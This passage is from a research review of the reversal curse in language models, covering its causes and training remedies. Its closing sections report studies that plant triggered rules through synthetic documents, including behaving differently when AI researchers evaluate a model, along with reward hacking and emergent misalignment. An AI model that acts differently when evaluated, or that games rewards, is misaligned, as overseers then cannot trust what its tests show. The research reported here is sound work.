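They find a related gap in chains of facts. A one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" in separate sentences does not learn to go from A to C in a single step, and its probability for C given A stays at or below 1/M. It can reach C if it writes down B first. So the reversal curse is one case of a more general failure of the weights to combine facts that appeared separately in training.

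### Memories that open from one side

The layers of a full-size transformer also contain a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. *DiffER* (2026), citing work by Geva, Meng and others, describes this part as a one-way memory of keys and values. Each unit has a key, which is the input pattern that activates it, and a value, which is the vector it then contributes. The output of the layer is

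output = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, summed over the units

where αᵢ is how strongly the input activates unit i, and vᵢ is that unit's value. Suppose one unit has a key that matches Daphne Barrington and a value that makes her film's title more likely. Reading her name activates the unit and brings up the title. Reading the title does not bring up her name, because the layer compares its input with keys and never with values.

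Results from model editing, which changes a stored fact by adjusting the weights directly without retraining the whole model, fit this description. If an edit changes a person's spouse from C to D, the model should also change its answer about who is married to D. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier studies that existing methods, including ROME (Meng and colleagues), fail to change this second answer, so an editor who wants both answers to change has to edit both directions.

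But the memory picture explains only why an entry cannot run backwards. A model could still store a second entry, with the title as key and the name as value, and models trained on a fact in both orders presumably do something similar. Training on one order doesn't produce that second entry because the gradient doesn't push the model to store it.

### Is the cause the order of the loss?

Kitouni and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem, which they call the factorization curse. They extend to any number of tokens the point they made with two, that a network can do well on one product of conditional probabilities and badly on another. With D tokens there are D! orders of prediction, so a text of four tokens has 24. For a permutation σ of the positions, the product is

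∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1) … x_σ(t−1))

A model has the factorization curse if the product of its token probabilities for a text changes when it predicts the tokens in some order other than the one it was trained in. Next-token training uses left-to-right order.

Kitouni and colleagues predict from this account that adding a copy of every training sentence with its tokens in reverse order will not teach a model the reverse direction when names have more than one token. The reversed Barrington sentence trains the model to produce "Barrington" after the title and then "Daphne", but an answer needs "Daphne" first. They tested this on invented pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key, and adding the reversed token sequences changed neither figure.

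The account also applies to facts that don't have the form "A is B". Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised a list of footballers in which each player's name comes before their statistics. The model may invent names when asked which players have a certain nationality, because training never required it to predict a name from attributes. If the cause is the order in which the loss trains the model to predict tokens, the remedy is to train on other orders, without adding new parts to the model.

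### Or a failure to recognise the same entity?

Wang and Sun tested whether a transformer can learn to reverse facts when trained with the usual left-to-right loss. They first replaced each entity's name with a single trainable embedding. Using six pairs of inverse relations, they trained the models on facts about one set of entities in both directions, so that the models could learn the rule. For a second set, they trained the models on each fact in only one direction and tested them on the other.

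Ordinary transformers succeeded here. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With between 2,500 and 100,000 entities in the first set, the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Even one-layer models reached 0.82 to 0.96. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best test score during a run of three million steps, but they are far above the zeros in the other experiments.

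Wang and Sun then put names back, giving each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and having ten entities share each token. The same kind of training now produced 0.0% accuracy on reversed facts, regardless of the model's depth.

They suggest two causes and treat both as instances of the binding problem, the old question in cognitive science of how a brain or network joins scattered pieces of information into one object. One is inconsistency. A transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name, but in its upper layers when it is about to output the name. If the network does not link these two representations, what it learns about Bob as an answer is not available when Bob is the subject of a question.

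The other is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Let a and b be the representations of two entities, and let α and β list how strongly their names activate the units of the layer that produces them. In a simplified layer, a training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that would help with a. The second is a side effect of learning about b, and it disappears only if the two names activate different units. The names of two people who share a surname will usually activate some of the same units, even if what the model should learn about one person has nothing to do with the other.

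To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of its name, so that the entity has the same representation in both roles. This model answered many reverse questions. Deeper versions did worse, as they expected if entanglement accumulates from layer to layer, and some scored almost zero when 20 entities shared each name token. Adding a memory layer that stores distinct names separately helped a great deal. The layer did not help an ordinary transformer, so they regard inconsistency as the main obstacle.

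These experiments show that the proposed causes can produce the curse in small models and that removing them can lift it. Wang and Sun did not test whether a large language model represents an entity differently in the two roles, and they call their explanation a conjecture. They also had to specify where in the network their model would find the entities, which would be hard to do for ordinary text.

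### Where the two accounts disagree

Kitouni and colleagues call the factorization curse "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". If this means that a model cannot learn the reverse direction from a loss with a fixed order, the nameless entities are a counterexample, because Wang and Sun kept the loss and the order and changed only how they fed the entities into the network. The formal definition of the curse is still consistent with this result, because it requires only that a model may do badly in an order it was not trained in. The loss does not determine what the model does in the reverse direction, so that must depend on something else.

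The accounts also differ over what would count as solving the reversal curse. Kitouni and colleagues consider it solved when a model that learns from many orders answers in both directions. Wang and Sun object that such training sidesteps the problem, because the model may still store the two directions as separate facts in its weights. This matters to someone who edits one direction and expects the other to change too, but not to a user who only wants to know who directed a film.

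Jeon and colleagues also challenge the order account. Masked diffusion models learn to restore blanked-out words, so training can teach one to recover A from "[blank] is B". The reverse question puts B first and the blank after it, and they argue that the objective alone does not explain why learning one should help with the other. They look for the explanation in weights that the model uses for both arrangements.

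Shared weights may also explain why Wang and Sun succeeded despite the pessimistic proofs. In the one-hot models, the forward and reverse links are separate, unconnected entries. Wang and Sun's entities had embeddings of 768 numbers, far fewer than the number of entities, so the network could not give every pair of entities an independent entry. This may have forced it to find regularities such as inverse relations. The explanation is tentative because Wang and Sun's models also saw far more examples than Zhu and colleagues' 140 pairs and trained for much longer, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

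### From one layer to large models

Zhu and colleagues leave the theory for multi-layer transformers open, so the evidence that these proofs apply to large models comes from experiments. Theorem 3.3 implies that the right name should be no more likely than other names the model learned as sources, which closely matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3. The pretrained model that Ma and colleagues trained on marriages stated in one direction also stayed at zero when tested in reverse. That model has neither the one-hot embeddings nor the fixed attention assumed in the proofs, so the result does not depend on those simplifications.

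Kitouni and colleagues found a similar pattern with real text. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on Wikipedia passages and asked it questions in both directions. It correctly answered 21% of the forward questions and about 5% of the reverse ones, and the reverse score had been about the same at the start of fine-tuning. They suspect that the model had already encountered some of these facts in the other order during pretraining.

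The language models' results match those of the one-layer matrix, but the mechanism may differ. Berglund and colleagues' test makes a usable reverse link unlikely for their prompts, but it does not show whether the weights hold no reverse link, as in the one-layer matrix, or one too weak to overcome other associations.

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that depth and training conditions can change the result. They trained 12-layer transformers with 206 million weights from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, the training data stated all 36 family relations. For the other half, they kept the facts about sons and daughters but left out every fact about who someone's father or mother was. They then tested the models on the missing facts. The test doesn't measure reversal alone, because a model could also work out someone's father by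 combining the remaining facts, such as who a woman's husband and son are.

Kim and colleagues varied only the random starting point and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so discourages memorising facts one by one. All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly. Those with weight decay below 1.0 consistently did badly on the missing facts. Above 1.0, some still failed while others were almost perfect, even though the loss and the order of the text were the same. One of the failed models they examined closely scored below 40%, not much better than picking at random among the three possible answers in the right family.

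The successful model had stored relations in a form that works in both directions. In its middle layers, a matrix M could represent a relation between a subject s and an object o through the score sᵀMo. Exchanging the two entities only requires transposing the matrix, since

sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s

One matrix can therefore hold both "husband" and "wife". Kim and colleagues fitted such matrices to part of the data and used them to identify relatives in held-out families, with more than 95% accuracy at the best layer. In the failed model, accuracy stayed low at every layer. They also report that editing a fact changed the reverse fact in models with this structure, but not in the others.

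This result rules out the claim that left-to-right transformers cannot reverse facts, and it shows how much reversal depends on favorable training data. Kim and colleagues trained their models only on eight family relations, with half of the families given in full. The result also fits the occasional correct reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw with connected facts. Kim and colleagues did not test whether pretraining on ordinary text ever builds such two-way matrices, or for which relations.

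## Training changes that restore the reverse, and what they store

The simplest remedy is to state each fact in both orders, but someone would have to write the second version of every fact in the training data. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that a program can apply to any text, and for training losses that need no new text.

### Reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues keep the left-to-right loss and train on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The model can tell from the syntax which version it is reading, much as it can tell French from English. The choice of what to keep in its original order turns out to matter a great deal. The Barrington sentence could become any of these:

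| What stays in order | Reversed sentence |
|---|---|
| Single words | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
| Names and titles | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Random chunks | Through Time / of A Journey / the director / Daphne Barrington is |

The first version puts the surname first, the same problem Kitouni and colleagues had when they reversed tokens. To see how this problem grows with the length of a name, Golovneva and colleagues trained small models on invented pairs. The training data included every forward link and half of the reverse links, and they tested the models on the other half.

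| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus reversed words | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus chunks of up to 3 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.2% |
| Plus chunks of up to 5 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Plus reversal with names intact | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Random chunks work if they are long enough to contain a whole name, and the developer doesn't have to run a program that finds names.

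In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, what models could recall depended closely on the format of the training text. When the reversed copies kept names intact, models recovered a person's full name from all six attributes 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. When the text was reversed word by word, the scores were 0.0% for the full name and 99.3% for the last name. No version could name a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name follows all the attributes, so the model apparently learns to produce it from all of them together.

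Training on reversed copies also works in fine-tuning. On the invented celebrities, reversing the order of random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's accuracy from 0.0% to 99.0% when it had to supply the name, and from 4.0% to 70.0% when it had to supply the description. Keeping only names intact gave 89.7% and 6.0%, because that method scrambles the descriptions. Accuracy in the forward direction changed by less than four percentage points.

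In pretraining, reversed text improved recall in the reverse direction but slightly lowered benchmark scores for the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues compared a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens in normal order, with others trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, which takes the same amount of computing. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the best of the reversed models named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the standard model. On nine common benchmarks, the model trained on text reversed in random chunks averaged 48.8, compared with 49.4 for the standard model and 47.5 for a standard model trained on only the same 1 trillion tokens. Reversed text is therefore most attractive to developers who are short of text rather than computing power.

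Reversed pretraining does not seem to give a model a general skill of reversing. When the experimenters used reversed fine-tuning to teach facts about the invented celebrities, the model with reversed pretraining recovered 78.3% of the names, while a standard model trained with the same amount of compute recovered 85.0%. The improvement came from reversing the sentences that stated those facts.

### Filling in blanks

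Another way to train a model to produce the source is to hide it. In masked language modelling, the training method of the 2018 model BERT, some tokens are blanked out and the model learns to restore them using the words on both sides. If the blank falls on the name in "[blank] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model is trained to produce "Daphne Barrington" from the title of her film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* proposed in 2023 that this kind of training might avoid the curse, pointing to GLM, which learns by filling in blanked-out passages.

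Most large models process text only from left to right, so they cannot use words after a blank. *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that avoids this limit. As Coda-Forno and colleagues describe it, each training example contains a text twice, first with blanks and then complete, and the loss counts only the complete copy. When the model predicts "Daphne" at the start of the second copy, it has already processed the title in the first. The method keeps the attention and loss of an ordinary language model. At test time, the prompt is a reverse question with no blanks.

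Coda-Forno and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets. They could run their main ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient, on three of them: sequences of three symbols, comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the set of invented celebrities. The table shows accuracy on reverse questions. Standard next-token models stayed near 0%.

| Dataset | Masked language model | Masked fine-tuning | Source never blanked |
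|---|---|---|---|
| Three symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between 86.4% and 45.0% is weak evidence of which method is better. The masked language model was BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, while masked fine-tuning used Gemma-3, which has 4 billion and was pretrained very differently. The data also helped both methods by stating many other facts in both directions (half of them for the celebrities, 40% for the comparisons and nearly all for the symbols).

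The last column matters most. When the model restores blanks directly and the source is never blanked, the source is never a prediction target, and the reverse direction vanishes. In masked fine-tuning, the loss still covers the source in the complete copy, so the model still trains to produce it. But the source also appears unblanked in the first copy, so the model can simply copy it from there. In this method, then, being a prediction target was not enough by itself, and the model had to produce the source when it could not read it.

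Another test on the three-symbol facts varied which positions could be blank during training. Masked fine-tuning reached some reverse accuracy whenever the source could be blank. The masked language model succeeded consistently only when both source and target were sometimes blank. In a related test, the target was never blanked during training, so it was visible at every step, yet the model scored 0% when asked for it in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a prediction bias and suggest that fine-tuning on replies alone may have a similar effect on the words of the prompt.

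BERT's success conflicts with an older finding by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Golovneva and colleagues cite, that models of this type do not escape the curse. The rate of blanking may partly explain the conflict. BERT usually blanks 15% of tokens, so the whole of a four-token name is hidden only about once in 2,000 passes (0.15⁴). In the other passes, at least part of the name remains visible as a clue. If the rate is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the whole name is hidden once in five passes, although much of the description is often hidden too.

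### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might hold one fact that it can read from either end, or two separate entries. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues looked at the activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt. They took them from the feed-forward layers at the point where the model is about to fill in the answer, and compared prompts by cosine distance:

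distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Averaged over 20 facts, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart under both training methods. For the masked language model, they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts.

Even if the activations for a fact and its reverse are far apart, the step from one to the other might be the same for every fact, much as subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "queen" in some models of word meaning. To test this, the experimenters subtracted the activation for each fact's reverse from the activation for the fact, then did the same with other facts in place of the reverse. They trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For masked fine-tuning,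 the probe did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated. For the masked language model, it failed mainly when the other fact had the same source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries, but they stress that they tested only linear structure and that a more complicated mapping could connect the two. Some distance between the activations is also inevitable even if both draw on a single store, because the activation for the forward question has to produce B and the one for the reverse question has to produce A. The two-way matrices of Kim and colleagues multiply one entity's vector by the other's, and subtracting activations might miss that. The two tests also disagree about how the entries are organised. Masked fine-tuning groups facts more strongly by source when measured by distance, but the masked language model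 does when measured by the probe. Editing one direction and checking whether the other changes, as Kim and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

The models did learn more than that A and B belong together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues grant that, judging by behaviour alone, one could say the masked language model had learned the reverse, and that whether it stores separate entries is only a question of how it does so.

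### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models write by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps. In training, a program picks a rate between 0 and 1 and blanks each token with that probability, and the model learns to restore the missing tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion weights, LLaDA, and tested it and other models on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next or the previous one, without fine-tuning.

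| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA beat Qwen2.5 by 4.4 points, or about 22 pairs, at producing the previous line. That lead could be chance, though Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA beat both rivals by a large margin. LLaDA's scores in the two directions are close mostly because it was much worse than its rivals at producing the next line. The three models were also trained on different data, so this test cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

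Jeon and colleagues provide better evidence. They fine-tuned five models on facts in one order and tested them in the other, on children and parents and on T-REx, a set of facts that link entities to descriptions. All five used LoRA adapters with the same settings apart from the learning rate. In the trained order, the diffusion models scored between 62% and 92%. Their reverse scores were far above those of the next-token models:

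| Model | Trained on parent to child | Trained on child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Dream is the most informative case because its developers made it by further training Qwen2.5, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). It therefore shares much of its pretraining with a model that almost never answered in reverse. The same paper, which introduces a successor to LLaDA, reports that LLaDA remained behind strong next-token models in general performance, so better reversal alone may not justify a developer switching to a diffusion model.

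To explain why learning to fill the blank in "[blank] is B" helps with "B is [blank]", Jeon and colleagues use a one-layer model in which a word B in the context adds this amount to the logit of A:

contribution = α · Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is a trained number that measures how strongly reading B supports the output A, and α is the share of attention from the blank to B. In most modern models, word positions affect attention but not the content that attention passes on, so changing the word order changes α but not Y(A, B).

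A training step on "[blank] is B" raises Y(A, B) and lowers Y(C, B) for every wrong answer C. To check that this helps with the reverse question, one can compare the slopes of the two losses with respect to all the numbers Y(v, B). If p is the model's probability for each token v in the trained arrangement, q its probability in the reverse question, and e is 1 for A and 0 for every other token, the product of the two slopes is

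α_p · α_q · Σᵥ (p(v) − e(v)) (q(v) − e(v)) > 0

Both brackets are negative for A and positive for every other token, so each product in the sum is positive. This means a small enough step that lowers one loss by changing these numbers also lowers the other.

The blank must still attend to B after the order changes. Jeon and colleagues show that the attention scores before and after the change tend to rise and fall together under RoPE, the most common way of encoding position. They prove that the correlation is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens, given an assumption about the statistics of the attention vectors that they call an idealisation. With ALiBi, another method that only adds a bonus or penalty for distance, the correlation is exactly 1.

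The theory therefore predicts that how a model encodes position affects reversal, and Jeon and colleagues tested this in one-layer models. Each training sequence contained a lowercase letter, its capital somewhere after it, and zeros as filler. In the reverse test, the capital came first and the model had to predict the lowercase letter.

| Encoding of position | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
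|---|---|---|
| Added to the content of each token | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All of these models scored above 97% in the trained order. A one-layer next-token model scored over 99% in that order and 0.00% in reverse. The theory predicts this ranking. BERT, which adds position to content, still did well on the celebrities in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment, but it had many layers, pretraining and other facts in both orders to help it. Jeon and colleagues also found that the attention scores and the slopes for the two arrangements were positively related in LLaDA and Dream.

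This account explains reversal by shared storage, but it is consistent with the evidence for two separate entries. The two arrangements share the link from B to A, while the link from A to B is a separate number, Y(B, A). Masked training strengthens both links from a single sentence because the blank sometimes falls on A and sometimes on B. A one-layer diffusion model thus holds two entries for each fact, as Coda-Forno and colleagues infer for their models.

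Jeon and colleagues do not explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent", or when it should not reverse a statement. Their letter task has no relations, so a model can get a perfect score by always swapping the two items.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, keep next-token prediction and add training sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Without these sentences, a reverse link from Bob to Alice served no purpose in training their one-layer model, and Theorem 3.3 showed that gradient descent leaves it out. Adding the sentences makes the link useful in training, so gradient descent learns it.

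The effect is visible in the four weights that distinguish one couple from the others. Each column is a name in the prompt, and each row is an answer.

| Answer | Alice in the prompt | Bob in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | g |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The lower left 1 is the forward fact, that Alice's husband is Bob. The 1s on the diagonal come from the identity sentences, and g is the reverse link, which no sentence trains directly. Gradient descent tends toward weights with a small nuclear norm, which for this table is

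√(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|)

The norm is 2.24 at g = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at g = 1, because the columns are then identical and the table holds a single pattern. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. Adding these sentences therefore makes the norm smaller with the reverse link than without it. Ma and colleagues prove, under the same assumptions as before, that the link is positive when the identity sentences are included.

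With g = 1, however, "Bob" supports the answers "Alice" and "Bob" equally. The word "wife" breaks the tie in the one-layer model because its vector is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", but in real models the two need not be opposites. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 100 invented marriages with these plain identity sentences, it never learned the reverse. When asked for a man's wife, it gave the man's own name about 60% of the time.

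They then reworded the sentence about Alice. The version that worked has three kinds of training line:

| Line | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fact, repeated six times | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| Bridge for the source | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| Bridge for the target | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test, absent from training | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

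The first and third lines give the same name for "Alice's husband" and "Bob". The second line states who the wife of "Alice's husband" is, and to pass the test, the model has to apply that fact to Bob. This is out-of-context reasoning, like concluding that Mike speaks Japanese after learning that he lives in Japan and that someone else who lives there speaks it.

Reverse accuracy rose from zero to about 50%, both for marriages and for parents and children. It depended heavily on the length of the names, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to 10% with three-token names such as Catalina. It also depended on weight decay, with 12% accuracy at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Ma and colleagues searched for the best settings and don't mention using separate couples to choose them, so the 50% may be slightly too high. They also kept the lines about each couple in the same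 training batch.

They claim to be the first to break the curse in left-to-right models without changing the training method or reversing the data. This is right in a narrow sense, since no line asks for Alice after mentioning Bob by name. But the second line is very close to a reversed fact, because it contains the reverse relation, "wife", refers to Bob by description, and has the source, Alice, as its answer. The claim still holds because the prompt already contains the word "Alice", so the model can answer by copying and learns nothing about the couple that the forward fact did not state.

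Copying is also the first thing the model learns. Early in training, it answered nearly every test question with the name in the question. The share of such answers fell to about 10% within 200 steps and then slowly rose again. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked fine-tuning, the model learned nothing about the reverse when it could copy the source, so the wording around the copied name must matter in the identity bridge. The identity bridge is therefore some evidence against the idea that the model must be trained to predict the source from the target's name, but it is consistent with the idea that the source must be a prediction target.

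Adding sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the training data saves little effort in practice. The writer must know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" and which name is the source. With that knowledge, the writer could instead add "Bob's wife is Alice", which is shorter and trains the model to predict the reverse directly.

### Leaving the weights as they are

Models can reverse a fact in the prompt, so a developer can also put the fact there and accept that the weights hold only one direction. Lampinen and colleagues tested this approach on 100 nonsense comparisons, such as the one about femp and glon, each of which appeared in ten documents. Its advantage over fine-tuning was smaller than with the celebrity documents, and they suspect this is because unfamiliar words interfere with reasoning over a long prompt.

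Their hardest test was an invented world of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. They put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt at a time because longer prompts confused the model. The model still did better on reversals with articles in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone sometimes produced correct reversals of these connected facts, perhaps because the model could infer them from other facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds even if it has only read "birds include eagles".

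Putting every document in the prompt for each question takes a lot of compute. Lampinen and colleagues therefore used the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to write new training data. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and to draw conclusions that linked one document with the rest, then fine-tuned on the results along with the original documents. This did about as well as having every document in the prompt on the celebrities, and often better on the invented world. The method again trains on reversed text, this time in ordinary English, and afterward the weights store both directions.

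The drawback is that someone must guess in advance which questions will come up. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure to learn things that are useless now but useful later. The term "latent learning" comes from rat experiments that Blodgett reported in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they later became hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. Similarly, a language model might train on "Plato taught Aristotle" and later be asked "Who taught Aristotle?"

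They propose giving the model a memory of individual training texts that it can search when it gets a question. A text search for "Aristotle" finds the sentence whichever name comes first. A retrieval system that always found a relevant text improved performance on many such tasks, from reversals to finding new goals in a maze. The researchers call this system an oracle because it was given information about which text was relevant. The results therefore show that a good memory would help, but the experiments didn't include one that could find the relevant text on its own. The model also had to learn to use the retrieved text, and for this it was important that some training examples could be solved with information from earlier in the same example.

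A model without a search tool can sometimes bring a fact into its context by writing it down. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". It gave the wrong line, although it could supply the second line when given the first. If it had recited the verse from the beginning, the correct line would have been in its context. To answer a question about who directed a film, it could list likely directors and recall the films each of them made.

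Jeon and colleagues caution that reasoning works on information already available and does not guarantee that a model can retrieve a fact from its weights in reverse. They limited every answer to 32 tokens, too few to work through a list of candidates, so the near-zero scores of Qwen3.5, which they describe as a reasoning model, don't show how much reasoning can help. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested did much better on reverse questions when they had room to reason. Listing candidates can only succeed if the model includes the right one. It is likely to include the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who is one of the most famous actors alive, and much less likely to include a director whose name appeared in a handful of training sentences.

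## From description to behaviour and from behaviour to description

Training text can also contain instructions for a model, and word order matters there too. Berglund and colleagues showed this in an experiment that accompanied their celebrity study. They wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned each pair into an instruction. One dataset put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]").

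For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, so that a model could learn how such instructions relate to replies. For the other 100, it contained only the instruction. The researchers trained Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, five times each, and then asked them the 100 questions. All the models scored above 80% when the instruction named the question first, and below 7% when it named the answer first.

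In the run that the paper plots, accuracy on answer-first instructions fluctuated between 0 and 7% without settling. A model picking trained answers at random would score less than 7%. But the answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model can sometimes be right by giving a trained answer that suits the question.

In an answer-first instruction, the answer is the source and the question is the target, so the model has to produce the source from the target to follow it. For each of the 1,000 solved pairs, the model had read both the answer-first instruction and the exchange in the opposite order. That is over 30 times as many two-way examples as in the main celebrity experiment, but they still did not help with the other 100 pairs. A developer who wants to install a rule by describing it should therefore write "When the marker appears, reply in French" rather than "Reply in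 French when the marker appears", or include both.

### Describing a behaviour without showing it

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues described seven invented chatbots but gave no examples of the tested behaviours. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 performed the right task on at most 6% of the test questions. It had scored 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring of one task. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead of copies, it scored 17%.

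The reversal curse cannot explain the failure with identical copies, because the chatbot's name came before its task both in the description and in the test. A failure to store the descriptions does not explain the low score with paraphrases either, since the models often did not use what they had stored. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task in response to prompts that were not in the training data, but they improved less at performing it. Accuracy fell further when a model had to combine two documents. When the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and a separate document said that the company Latent had released Pangolin, the best score was 9%.

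Even a weak tendency to act on a description can become strong if later training rewards it. The researchers tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. They asked a Llama model with 7 billion weights, in English, to write film reviews, and gave up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 steps, models trained on documents about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. Models trained without those documents never found the bonus and stayed at about 0.95. Presumably the descriptions made occasional German replies likely enough for training to reinforce them.

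During this work, the researchers also noticed the reversal curse with a sentence about the mayor of an invented town. They suggested shuffling the order of items in training text.

### Thousands of documents about one behaviour

In 2026, researchers trained models on descriptions at a much larger scale. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of articles, posts and papers that treat an invented fact as true, and another model is trained on them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses this method to make Qwen3.5-27B output a chosen marker. For each key fact, the experimenters generated 75 types of document, 40 ideas for each type, and between 1 and 10 documents for each idea. If every number from 1 to 10 was equally likely, that makes about 16,500 documents per fact. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for one pass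 through the documents. The loss was ordinary next-token prediction, so the model was trained to predict the words that describe a condition as well as the words that describe the behaviour.

Such documents can describe a rule with a trigger. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) asked two models to write texts of three to five paragraphs explaining that language models write type hints if and only if AI researchers are evaluating those models. Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The request names the behaviour before the condition, which is the order in which Llama-1 failed to act on instructions. Texts of several paragraphs in varied styles probably state the rule in both orders, but an experimenter who relies on this should check.

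Training on large numbers of documents can also damage a model's other abilities or fail to have the intended effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) mixes its documents about a behavioural profile with general web text, and compares scores on two standard benchmarks before and after training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens), mixed equally with ordinary pretraining text. The documents are about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. They present it as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix such flaws.

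The aim was to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful much more broadly. If the model had learned that reward hacking is acceptable, practising it might not make the model worse in other ways. The documents did not have this protective effect. This suggests that a model may not only recite a description without acting on it, but also draw conclusions from later examples that the description does not determine.

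A model's statements about itself can also serve as training text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a version that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The resulting model was misaligned slightly more often than the one that had supplied the self-reports, and the increase was in its actions rather than its statements. Fine-tuning on self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

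This looks like a model acting on a description, but the experimenters point to another possible cause, subliminal learning. A model can acquire traits from text that another model wrote even if the text never mentions those traits, especially when the two share starting weights. Both models here were versions of GPT-4.1. One test would be to have a model from another family reword the self-reports. If training on the reworded reports still caused harm, their content would be the more likely cause.

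### Stating a habit learned from examples

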